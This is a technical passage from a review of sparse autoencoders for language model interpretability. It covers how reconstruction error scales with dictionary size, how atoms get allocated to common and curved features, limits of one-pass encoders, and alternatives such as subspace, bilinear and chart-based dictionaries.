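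Without a floor, the measured exponents fall inside the range the theory allows, 0.08 to 0.27. This is weak support, because that range would include almost any slow decline. The measurements also cannot show whether the SAEs behave like points or flats, since undertraining lowers the measured exponent and could make a flat-like rate look point-like.

When the fit includes an error floor, the measured exponents are higher than either rate predicts. An exponent of 0.39 would require an intrinsic dimension m of about 10 for flats or 5 for points, and the true gap may be wider because the estimates of m are probably too low. The estimated floors may be too high, which would make the rest of the error appear to fall faster than it does. Alternatively, an activation may combine several features of lower dimension, each with its own atoms, in which case the formula should not use the intrinsic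 dimension of the whole set.

The theory also predicts that the exponent falls as the intrinsic dimension m rises, and the synthetic sets support this. In Gemma 2 2B, the exponent fitted with a floor hardly changes across the three layers, although m differs between them. In Gemma 2 9B, it is lowest at the layer with the highest m. Three layers per model are too few to settle whether the prediction holds in these models. A better test would need dictionaries trained to convergence over a wide range of sizes at many layers.

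## Do wider dictionaries find rare features or subdivide common ones?

A wider dictionary can subdivide features that a smaller one already had or add features that it lacked. Among the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one atom for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake atoms with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Only the earthquake atoms bring the list of features closer to complete, but both kinds of addition can lower the reconstruction error, so a falling error cannot be used to tell them apart.

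### Dividing a fixed number of atoms

Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out N atoms among the features. They adapt a model that Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, built to describe how neural networks divide their capacity. It assumes that each atom serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Errors and sparsity penalties then simply add up across features, and the average loss is

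$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of tokens on which feature i is present, $n_i$ is the number of atoms it gets, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. Real features overlap, as Michaud and colleagues admit, so the model is a simplification.

Suppose first that every feature is a fixed direction with a fixed strength. One atom fully reproduces each feature, so the best dictionary of N atoms gives one to each of the N most common features. If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the features left out contribute a loss proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. The error then falls as a power law even though no feature is curved, so the exponents measured on real dictionaries could reflect how common features are instead of their shape.

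Now suppose that features are curved, so that each further atom helps a little and $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. In the best allocation, moving one atom from any feature to any other must not help. The gain from the last atom, $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-\beta-1}$, must then be the same for every feature that has atoms, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

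The list of features found ends roughly where $n_i$ drops to 1, and its length depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

If β is larger than α, γ is below 1 and the allocation declines slowly, so the number of features found, D, grows in proportion to N. For α = 0.5 and β = 1, D is about a quarter of the number of atoms, and this fraction hardly changes as the dictionary grows.

If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges however many features there are. The most common feature then keeps a fixed fraction of all the atoms. Setting $n_i = 1$ in $n_i \approx N i^{-\gamma}/\zeta(\gamma)$, where ζ(γ) is that sum, gives

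$$D \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.73, so a dictionary with a thousand times as many atoms finds only about 160 times as many features. The most common feature takes up about 30% of the dictionary.

One curved feature is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million atoms in which only the most common feature was curved and every other feature needed one atom. With α = 0.5 and β well below α, the dictionary found 3 million features and used the other 97 million atoms on the curved one. Balancing the gains by hand for β = 0.1 gives nearly the same result, as shown in the last column of the table.

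| Atoms N | Features found if all are curved | Features found if only the most common is curved |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 380 | 3,050 |
| 1 million | 10,600 | 107,000 |
| 100 million | 305,000 | 3.3 million |

### Which regime are real models in?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. They estimate α from how often the atoms of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. Firing frequency fell with rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in the other, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls with rank to the power −(1 + α), so these slopes would put α between about −0.4 and −0.3. A negative α would mean that the number of features discovered keeps pace with dictionary size, at least over the range they measured. The evidence is weak in either case, because splitting a common feature into a thousand atoms of similar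 frequency also flattens the curve. They also estimate α from the scaling exponents of language models, which gives 0.07 to 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial features. On hollow spheres of radius 1 in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of only about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 atoms, and it was still falling at the end. This exponent probably understates β because the loss includes the penalty on coefficients. With λ = 0.1, no dictionary can bring the loss below about 0.0975 for a point at distance 1 from the centre, so the part that extra atoms can remove must fall faster than the total. If that part follows the rate for covering a set with points, β is 2/m, and for α = 0.5 any common feature with more than four intrinsic dimensions would slow discovery. At the rate for flats, 4/m, the threshold is eight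 dimensions.

The best evidence against the bad regime is that the loss plateaus early when a feature's distance from the centre varies. It levelled off after about two atoms per dimension of the subspace, one for each direction and one for its opposite. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way. A feature that stops absorbing atoms this early cannot use up the atoms that other features need. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying distance more realistic than a hollow sphere, where the distance is fixed.

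It may depend on the encoder, however. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the loss, including its penalty on coefficients, with an ideal encoder that can assign any code to each activation. If two atoms with different directions add up to a reconstruction, a single atom in the direction of that reconstruction gives the same accuracy with a smaller coefficient than their two combined, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. When atoms are plentiful, the loss therefore favours a separate atom for every ray of data. Points at different distances in the same direction share a ray, so a thick shell has as many rays as a hollow sphere, and an ideal encoder would keep subdividing both down to a resolution set by λ. On this account, the early plateau comes from the limits of what an ordinary encoder can learn, and a better encoder trained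 on the same loss could make the subdivision worse.

Scaling curves cannot settle the matter. In the model, the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ when α is the smaller exponent and as $N^{-\beta}$ when β is, so a fitted exponent shows only the smaller of the two. The frequency of the rarest feature found has the same defect, since it falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in one case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the other. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had an even chance of its own atom when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of atoms that ever fired. That fits an exponent near zero, but it could be either α or β. (At this rate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion working atoms. The model could name every London borough, and its largest dictionary had atoms for about 60% of them.)

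Michaud and colleagues also looked for subdivision directly. If thousands of atoms covered one low-dimensional curved feature, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. They found few such atoms in Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in 250 million tokens. This is evidence against heavy subdivision of circles and other simple shapes, but only weak evidence against subdivision of higher-dimensional features, where atoms have much more room to spread out. Ten thousand atoms scattered over a 20-dimensional sphere would typically have a cosine of only about 0.7 to their nearest neighbour.

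### New directions, variants and combinations

A more direct approach is to insert atoms from a large dictionary into a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) does this with SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. If inserting an atom lowers the smaller SAE's error, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the atom duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents. Atoms whose cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error, so the paper uses that threshold to sort atoms into the two groups.

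In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 atoms, 657 atoms in the larger one counted as new and the other 879 resembled atoms in the smaller one. On this count, most of the 768 extra atoms went to new directions and only about a hundred to finer versions of old ones, which looks like the favourable regime. But these dictionaries are tiny, and the test cannot distinguish a new feature from a new piece of a high-dimensional one, because a piece with a cosine of 0.6 to its neighbours would also lower the error.

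Some extra atoms combine existing features, rather than representing new features or pieces of a curved one. With three colours and three shapes, six atoms can describe any coloured shape using two at a time. Nine atoms, one for each combination, need only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a larger dictionary. With 2,304 atoms and about four active at once, the small SAE explained 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary's directions. It split an atom for Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany.

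Dorrell shows that the same loss also breaks up hierarchies. An optimal dictionary never contains an atom for labradors that fires only when an atom for dogs fires, whatever the angle between the two. Training can lower the loss by merging the atoms or by making them mutually exclusive, so that the dog atom doesn't fire on labradors. This can happen without curvature, and the allocation model leaves it out because it assumes that features are independent. A dictionary could therefore use more atoms for familiar content than the model predicts.

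Some evidence suggests that wider dictionaries keep what narrower ones found. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. We would expect this if a fixed list of basic features existed. However, this result does not show how fast the set grows compared with N, which separates the two regimes.

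### Capture, shattering and dilution

Counting atoms per feature also leaves out how those atoms work together. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, here for a feature manifold with span dimension p:

- **Capture** means that one fixed group of at most p atoms reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a chosen error.
- **Shattering** means that different atoms cover different regions, with little overlap, so that moving along the manifold passes activity from one atom to the next.
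- **Dilution** means that several atoms fire at each point and the active groups overlap heavily, but no group of about p atoms accounts for the whole.

They call the last two "tiling". All three can reconstruct the manifold well. For a circle, the exact three-atom dictionary comes close to capture, though it needs one more atom than p because coefficients cannot be negative.

Their recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture follows from good reconstruction. The dictionary must contain p atoms that span exactly the manifold's subspace. Its coherence μ, the largest cosine between any two atoms (ignoring sign), must satisfy

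$$\mu < \frac{1}{2p-1}.$$

If the reconstruction error on the manifold is then at most λ, an ideal sparse encoder captures the manifold with an error of the same order, because when atoms are nearly perpendicular, no other small set of atoms can approximate the right one.

The condition is strict, because a single pair of similar atoms in the dictionary violates it. For p = 2, no two atoms may have a cosine similarity of 1/3 or more. Even 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would include a pair with a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which limits the theorem to p of 5 or less. Trained atoms lie closer together than random ones, so the limit for them is tighter. The theorem also assumes that the right p atoms are in the dictionary, so it cannot show that training will find them.

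To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built activations in a 128-dimensional space from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, of which between 3 and 25 were active at a time (k), then measured how much of each shape a group of about p atoms could reconstruct. The 512 atoms were enough to cover all 48 shapes, whose subspaces add up to about 126 dimensions, but the groups captured the shapes best at k = 4 and worse on either side. With fewer active atoms, unrelated shapes shared atoms, and with more, redundant atoms fired at each point. Four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so four active atoms cannot reproduce them exactly, and the SAEs with enough active atoms to do so spread each shape across redundant atoms.

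Results from language models are similar. Bhalla and colleagues collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as temperature, colour, age and the day of the week, using prompts in which little else varied. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along one of these, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes. The team then trained SAEs of five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

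None of the designs achieved compact capture. As the number of atoms allowed in a group increased, the share of a manifold they could explain kept rising well past the span dimension before it levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues say that the full group in a diluted manifold is often ten times as large as the span dimension. When the manifold represented calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and so fired once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. No single atom showed that years form a continuous sequence.

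This is fragmentation, but much milder than the bad regime of the allocation model predicts. These concepts have small spans, so ten times the span is tens of atoms, whereas the simulation used millions of atoms on one feature. If every feature took ten times as many atoms as necessary, a dictionary would find a tenth as many features, but the number found would still grow in proportion to N.

### Putting the pieces back together

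If a manifold is spread over many atoms, one could try to work out which atoms belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, since atoms that jointly span a subspace may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of firing instead. They record each atom as $s_i = +1$ when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

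$$\log P(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} s_i\, J_{ij}\, s_j .$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each atom fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly two atoms depend on each other once the state of all the others is known, and is zero if they don't. Captured manifolds should have mostly positive couplings, because their atoms fire together, and shattered ones mostly negative couplings, because their atoms exclude one another. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method therefore ignores the sign, searches for groups of atoms with strong couplings, and keeps the groups whose activity varies in only a few dimensions.

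Applied to one SAE for Llama, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain a measurement is in scientific writing. Of the five similarity measures compared, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure (the probability that one atom fires given that another does) separated known concepts most cleanly, but the comparison used only three concepts with three atoms each.

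Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many atoms respond to more than one concept, which obscures the couplings. Rare atoms also require much more data. Two unrelated atoms that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together by chance about once in 100 million tokens, so it takes several hundred million tokens of ordinary text to establish that two such atoms never fire together. Regrouping also cannot recover a feature that has no atoms.

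### High scores with most features missing

The true list of features in a language model is unknown, so we can't count how many have no atom. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore generated activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. The features had no curvature, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 atoms, enough for one per feature. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they do in practice, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

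A dictionary can miss rare features with almost no loss of explained variance, which matters for any safety claim about rare behaviour. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the rarer half of the features, 1,600 in all, supplies only about 0.7% of the total variance.

A dictionary that reconstructs fairly well may lack even the common features. When every feature was equally frequent, the same three designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet in one of them only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. By the rough estimate used earlier for encoders that score each atom separately, a random dictionary with 20 of 3,200 atoms active in 100 dimensions would explain about 63% of pure noise, which may explain why reconstruction was fairly good without the features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this test, so they could be recovered from the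 data.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also found that a dictionary can match the true features better yet reconstruct activations worse. This test was larger, with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies, and SAEs with 4,096 atoms. Matryoshka SAEs, in which successively larger parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own, matched the true features best but were among the poorer SAEs at reconstruction.

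## Would a better encoder or another kind of dictionary remove the limit?

An SAE reconstructs an activation badly either because no k of its atoms fit or because the encoder misses k atoms that do. The best k-term error splits the total between the two causes:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 \;=\; \underbrace{E_k(x,D)^2}_{\text{dictionary}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 - E_k(x,D)^2}_{\text{encoder}} .$$

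A better encoder can reduce only the second term, the error beyond what the best choice of atoms would leave. The lower bounds from counting subspaces and bits apply to the first term, so they hold for every encoder, and only a different dictionary can reduce that term. The encoder's share of the error may be large on pure noise. By the earlier estimates for d = 768 and k = 32, a one-pass encoder with a million atoms leaves about 57% unexplained, compared with a minimum of 32% for the best choice of atoms. Nobody knows the exact split for a language model, because that would require finding the best atoms for each activation.

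### Where a one-pass encoder goes wrong

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example of three features with directions 120° apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction and sets negative values to zero returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so it underestimates the strongest feature and misses the other two.

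Part of this loss would occur with any encoder. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as the original ones, and no method could tell the two cases apart. But a code of 0.4 and 0.2 reproduces the activation perfectly with two atoms, so the 25% of the squared length that the encoder's code leaves unexplained is entirely encoder error.

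The encoder fails because the right coefficient for one atom depends on which other atom is active. Between the first and second directions, the first coefficient follows one linear rule, and between the first and third it follows another. A single score with a threshold can follow only one of them. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this happens whenever a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. They call the resulting loss the amortisation gap, since the encoder learns one cheap rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each. In the notation used here, the proof runs as follows:

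1. The encoder's score for atom i is a weighted sum of the true coefficients, $\sum_j C_{ij} c_j$. The N × N matrix C describes how much each atom contributes to the score of every other.
2. Suppose that any two atoms can be active together. The score for atom i must then equal $c_i$ whatever the value of $c_j$, so $C_{ij}$ must be zero.
3. C therefore has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives it rank N.
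4. But the scores depend on the coefficients only through the activation, which has d numbers, so the rank of C is at most d. Since N is larger than d, this is a contradiction.

O'Neill and colleagues prove this for ReLU encoders and leave TopK and JumpReLU to future work. The argument seems to apply to those too, because both pass on the scores of the chosen atoms unchanged.

The theorem does not give the size of the gap. It requires exact recovery of every possible code, and many pairs of features may never occur together in a real model. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that earlier papers proved recovery with high probability for random codes, which allows failure on some. As a rough calculation, suppose 50 random atoms are active at strength 1 in 2,304 dimensions. The other 49 typically shift each active atom's score by about 0.15. The lowest score among the active atoms is then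 about 0.67, and the highest among a million inactive ones is about 0.7. So even with a perfect dictionary, the encoder would begin to choose wrong atoms at this size, and it would miss weaker features much sooner.

The activation still contains enough information to determine the code. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, requires d to be at least a constant times k log(N/k). For 50 atoms out of a million, k log(N/k) is about 500.

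Cui and colleagues go further and conclude that complete recovery is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. They derive a formula for the best SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, and find that it recovers all features only when almost every activation contains at most one feature. However, their loss has no sparsity penalty. With a ReLU encoder, 2d atoms pointing both ways along each coordinate axis reconstruct every activation exactly, so the theorems cannot hold for ReLU dictionaries of that size without a further restriction. The three-feature example is still correct, but a better encoder would avoid part of its loss.

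One proposed remedy gives more weight in the loss to coordinates that seem to mix fewer features. It raised an automated interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers of the language model Pythia-160M. The remedy changes which atoms the SAE learns, but the encoder still works in one pass.

### What a stronger search gains

O'Neill and colleagues compared the usual SAE encoder with two stronger ones: an encoder with an added hidden layer, and sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for every activation. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, they measured the correlation between the true and recovered coefficients. When the encoders were trained on the true codes, the hidden layer raised this correlation by about 0.1. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by over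 10%, and both stronger encoders found directions closer to the true ones. Better search can therefore improve the dictionary, because training fits the atoms to the codes that the encoder assigns. The hidden layer's advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

The gain on a real model was smaller. They trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on a layer of GPT-2 small.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active atoms | Atoms that never fired |
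|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 6.1% | 36 | 11% |
| With a hidden layer | 5.5% | 31 | 22% |
| Sparse coding | 7.0% | about 19 | 0% |

The hidden layer reduced the error by a tenth. Judging by the exponents measured for SAEs on GPT-2 small and Llama, the same reduction without it would take between 1.5 and 3 times as many atoms. Sparse coding used far fewer active atoms, so its error is hard to compare with the others. The team had also not tuned it for this scale. Engels and colleagues also tried gradient pursuit, a stronger search, on already trained dictionaries, but it reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly.

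O'Neill and colleagues think that Bricken and colleagues were too cautious in avoiding stronger encoders, because many layers of computation produce an activation and later layers are not limited to one linear step. They asked GPT-4o to describe 500 atoms from each dictionary and then use the descriptions to predict when the atoms fire. The median score was about 0.6 for the one-pass encoder and 0.83 for the encoder with the hidden layer. This shows that the second encoder's atoms are easier to describe, but it does not test whether the model uses them.

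Another option is matching pursuit, which repeatedly subtracts the best-matching atom. In the three-feature example, it takes 0.3 of the first direction and then 0.15 of the second, which lowers the unexplained share from 25% to 6%. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the coefficients after each step, so it finds 0.4 and 0.2 and leaves nothing unexplained. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues build matching pursuit without the refitting into an SAE and test it on images of handwritten digits. They find that ordinary encoders rely on nearly perpendicular atoms, which makes correlated features hard to extract. With matching pursuit, each extra atom is guaranteed to improve the reconstruction, but choosing k atoms takes k passes over the dictionary.

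### How hard is it to find the best atoms?

Checking every combination would find the best k atoms, but with 16,384 atoms and k = 50 there are about 10¹⁴⁶ combinations. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can do it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP. Even guaranteeing an error within some fixed factor of the best is NP-hard.

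The problem stays just as hard when the dictionary's atoms are nearly perpendicular, and so have a low coherence μ. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (Çivril, 2018) proves this for μ below a fixed constant, however small that constant is. If μ may be slightly larger than 1/k, guaranteeing an error within a constant factor of the best is also hard, assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the Unique Games problem.

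Guarantees exist for dictionaries with lower coherence. Çivril quotes a theorem that orthogonal matching pursuit has an error of at most √(1 + 6k) times the best possible if the coherence μ is at most 1/(3k). At k = 50, μ would have to be below 0.007. But 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions always include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.019, by the Welch bound. For a dictionary of this size, the guarantee therefore can't apply above k = 17, where it still allows 103 times the best squared error.

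None of this shows that the search is hard for trained dictionaries. Çivril's proof constructs special atoms from error-correcting codes, and he stresses that it implies nothing about compressed sensing, where the dictionaries are closer to random. But because the search is hard in the worst case, a poor result from a good algorithm cannot prove that the dictionary lacks a better combination.

### What continuity costs

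An encoder whose output varies continuously with the activation has a further limit. Suppose it encodes each activation as n numbers, and the activations include an n-dimensional sphere of radius ρ (a circle if n = 1, or the surface of a ball if n = 2). By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, the encoder gives the same code to some pair of opposite points on the sphere. The decoder then gives the same output for both. Since the points are 2ρ apart, the error is at least ρ for one or both of them, so the worst-case error on the sphere is no smaller than if the decoder always output the sphere's centre.

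No single number can distinguish every point on a circle while varying continuously. The angle has to jump from 360° back to 0°, but two coordinates are enough to describe the circle without a jump. Hassler Whitney proved that 2m continuous numbers are enough for any smooth m-dimensional manifold.

Sparse codes avoid the Borsuk–Ulam restriction because they consist of N numbers, most of them zero. The related argument from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, given earlier for a flat disc, still applies to continuous SAEs that use at most k atoms per input. Whether an SAE is continuous depends on how it selects atoms.

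| How the method selects atoms | Is the reconstruction continuous? |
|---|---|
| ReLU, with or without a hidden layer | Yes |
| Exact minimisation of squared error plus a penalty on coefficients | Yes |
| TopK | No, it jumps when two atoms tie for last place |
| JumpReLU and Gated | No, they jump when a score crosses its threshold |
| Matching pursuit | No, it jumps when two atoms match equally well |

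The lower bound from Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the discontinuous designs, but with them a tiny change in the activation can change which atoms appear in the explanation.

Requiring only continuity also allows codes that are unusable in practice. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) describes an infinite set of mutually perpendicular vectors whose lengths shrink slowly towards zero. A single number, roughly the vector's length, can encode every vector continuously and to any accuracy. But the decoder has to change between perpendicular directions while that number barely changes, so the slightest rounding error would ruin the result.

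They therefore require both the encoder and the decoder to be Lipschitz with a constant γ, which means that neither can move two points more than γ times as far apart as they were. The best worst-case error with n numbers is then the stable width,

$$w^*_{n,\gamma}(A) \;=\; \inf_{a,\,M}\ \sup_{x\in A}\ \lVert x - M(a(x))\rVert ,$$

where a is the encoder and M the decoder. This width cannot fall at a faster polynomial rate than $e_n$, the covering radius from Carl's inequality. Their proof shows that each number in the code contributes at most log₂(1 + 16γ²) bits each time the error halves, or about six bits for γ = 2. No stable encoder and decoder, however elaborate, can beat the metric entropy of the set.

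They can come close to it, since Cohen and colleagues also prove that

$$w^*_{26n,\,2}(A) \;\le\; 3\,e_n(A).$$

For the step functions used earlier, 520 numbers are enough for an error of 0.003, while a flat subspace needs at least 6,900 dimensions. The proof picks 2ⁿ points that cover the set, maps them into 26n dimensions without changing any distance by more than a factor of two, and extends the map to all other points. It gives no reason to expect any of the 520 numbers to be interpretable. For an activation with 2,304 coordinates, the bound is useful only for sets that need fewer than about 88 bits, because beyond that the code would contain more numbers than the activation itself.

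### Atoms shaped like the edges of images

Results from image analysis show how much a better-suited dictionary can help. Kutyniok and colleagues extend the earlier comparison, on idealised images with a smooth edge, to three-dimensional solid bodies. The table gives the rates at which the squared error falls and the number of active atoms needed for an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

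| Atoms | Rate in 2D | Active atoms for 1% | Rate in 3D | Active atoms for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier waves | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 | k^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Wavelets | k⁻¹ | 100 | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Shearlets | k⁻² | 10 | k⁻¹ | 100 |

The shearlet rate is also optimal in three dimensions under the same limit on search depth. Curvelets, which Emmanuel Candès and David Donoho introduced in 2004, reach the same rate as shearlets in two dimensions.

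Wavelets approximate edges badly because they are as wide as they are long, so it takes many small ones to follow an edge closely. Over a length ℓ, a smooth edge deviates from a straight line by an amount proportional to ℓ². The best atom is therefore a thin strip of length ℓ and width about ℓ², aligned with the edge. The error from approximating a curved set with a tangent flat depends on the same quadratic deviation.

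Curvelets and shearlets still work by adding up atoms, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better directions. An SAE learns its directions and could in principle find the equivalent for activations. Selecting which atoms to use need not be complicated either. For shearlets, keeping the k largest projections and adding up the corresponding atoms from a second, matching set reaches the optimal rate up to logarithms, even though the atoms overlap. But the designers had the great advantage of knowing the shape of the set in advance.

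Good atoms also have a limited advantage in high dimensions. Kutyniok and colleagues note that the proof of the optimal rate extends beyond three dimensions, where the error for an edge of dimension m falls at best as k^(−2/m) with k active atoms. For m = 20, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many active atoms, even with a perfect dictionary.

### Subspaces as atoms

Several recent proposals change what an atom is. The simplest replaces single directions with subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first show why single directions struggle. If a feature fills some patch of directions in a p-dimensional subspace and only k < p atoms may describe it, the number of atoms it needs grows at least like

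$$N \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p/k\,-\,1}.$$

This is the growth found earlier for arbitrary activations, with p in place of d. They also show that, because of the penalty on coefficients, extra atoms lower the loss even when p perpendicular ones are enough. The penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ, and together these errors have length λ√p. An extra atom pointing along the combined error reduces the loss by more than the atom's coefficient adds to the penalty.

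Their SAE arranges atoms in groups and can use every atom in the s groups with the strongest response. An added penalty removes dimensions that a group does not need. They prove that, for a single feature under idealised conditions, the loss is lowest when one group covers the feature's whole subspace.

In Mistral-7B, the activations for the months form a ring. An ordinary SAE had 77 atoms that responded to month names, and the 12 most important accounted for 28% of the activity in that set. The subspace method found 8 groups, and the top two accounted for 67%. Inside the main group, the months formed a complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, groups also reduced absorption, in which an atom for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific atom activates instead. The reconstructions were worse at the same budget.

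Approximation theory would predict worse reconstruction from grouped atoms. If 16,384 atoms form groups of five and ten groups are active, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible subspaces, compared with 10¹⁴⁶ if any 50 atoms could be active. The ungrouped dictionary can also use every grouped combination, so grouping the same atoms can never lower the best possible error. But grouping can make the search easier, and it keeps the pieces of a feature together, which ordinary SAEs fail to do when they dilute a manifold over many atoms.

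A group works well for the months because they form a ring that lies in a plane. A feature that curves through hundreds of dimensions would need a group with hundreds of coordinates, and that group would describe the space containing the feature but not the feature's shape.

### Quadratic atoms and charts

Quadratic atoms can describe some shapes directly. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace each direction with a symmetric matrix $W_i$ and compute its coefficient as

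$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x .$$

The decoder adds up these matrices to reconstruct $xx^\top$, the table of all products of two coordinates of the activation. In the most restricted version, each matrix is built from one direction and measures the activation's squared projection onto it. A less restricted version combines a few directions in each matrix, so an atom can respond to everything inside an ellipsoid, or to one direction but not another. The most general version allows any symmetric matrix.

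Dooms and colleagues report that features with several dimensions are common in language models, and that combining directions systematically lowers the reconstruction error. Dictionaries trained with different restrictions recovered the same subspace of the activations, but with different atoms. In Qwen 3.5, one atom responded to years and another to words related to the United States.

These errors are not comparable with those of ordinary SAEs, because the target is $xx^\top$ rather than x. A vector that leaves 10% of x unexplained leaves 19% of $xx^\top$ unexplained. The target also loses the sign of the activation, since x and −x give the same matrix. This saves an atom when a direction and its opposite represent one concept, but makes them indistinguishable when they represent different concepts. A coefficient that is equal at every point of a ring indicates that the activation is on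 the ring, but not where. Dooms and colleagues display the position by projecting the activation onto the main directions of the atom's matrix, which takes two or three more numbers.

A chart gives the position directly. It is a curved patch with m coordinates, like a map of part of the Earth, and a decoder turns the coordinates back into an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) may describe the closest existing method, which uses a deep network as the decoder. The encoder adds noise to each number in the code and learns how much to add. When a number isn't useful for the current input, the noise drowns it out and a gate shuts it off, so different inputs can use different numbers. The paper proves that the best solution recovers the structure of each manifold in certain sets made of several low-dimensional manifolds. On data that included language model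 activations, the method gave sparser codes than SAEs of equal capacity without a larger error.

### The bits that no atom can save

Richer atoms let a feature use fewer active coefficients. Approximating a set with m = 20 to second order took about 230 active atoms in the earlier comparison. A quadratic chart achieves the same accuracy with 20 coordinates, because those coordinates determine how far the patch has bent. But the chart has to store one vector for its centre, 20 for the tangent directions and 210 for the curvature, or about 530,000 numbers when d = 2,304.

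A better encoder or another kind of dictionary cannot reduce the total information needed to locate a point. For m = 20, halving the squared error always takes ten more bits. The kind of atom determines only how many of those bits identify a piece of the set and how many give a position within it.

| Pieces | Growth in the number of pieces | Extra bits to name a piece | Extra bits for the position |
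|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,024 times | 10 | 0 |
| Flats | 32 times | 5 | 5 |
| Quadratic charts | 10 times | 3.3 | 6.7 |

A better-suited dictionary therefore makes the error fall faster as N grows, but it cannot overcome the limit imposed by the set's entropy. It moves information from the list of atoms into coordinates that someone still has to interpret.

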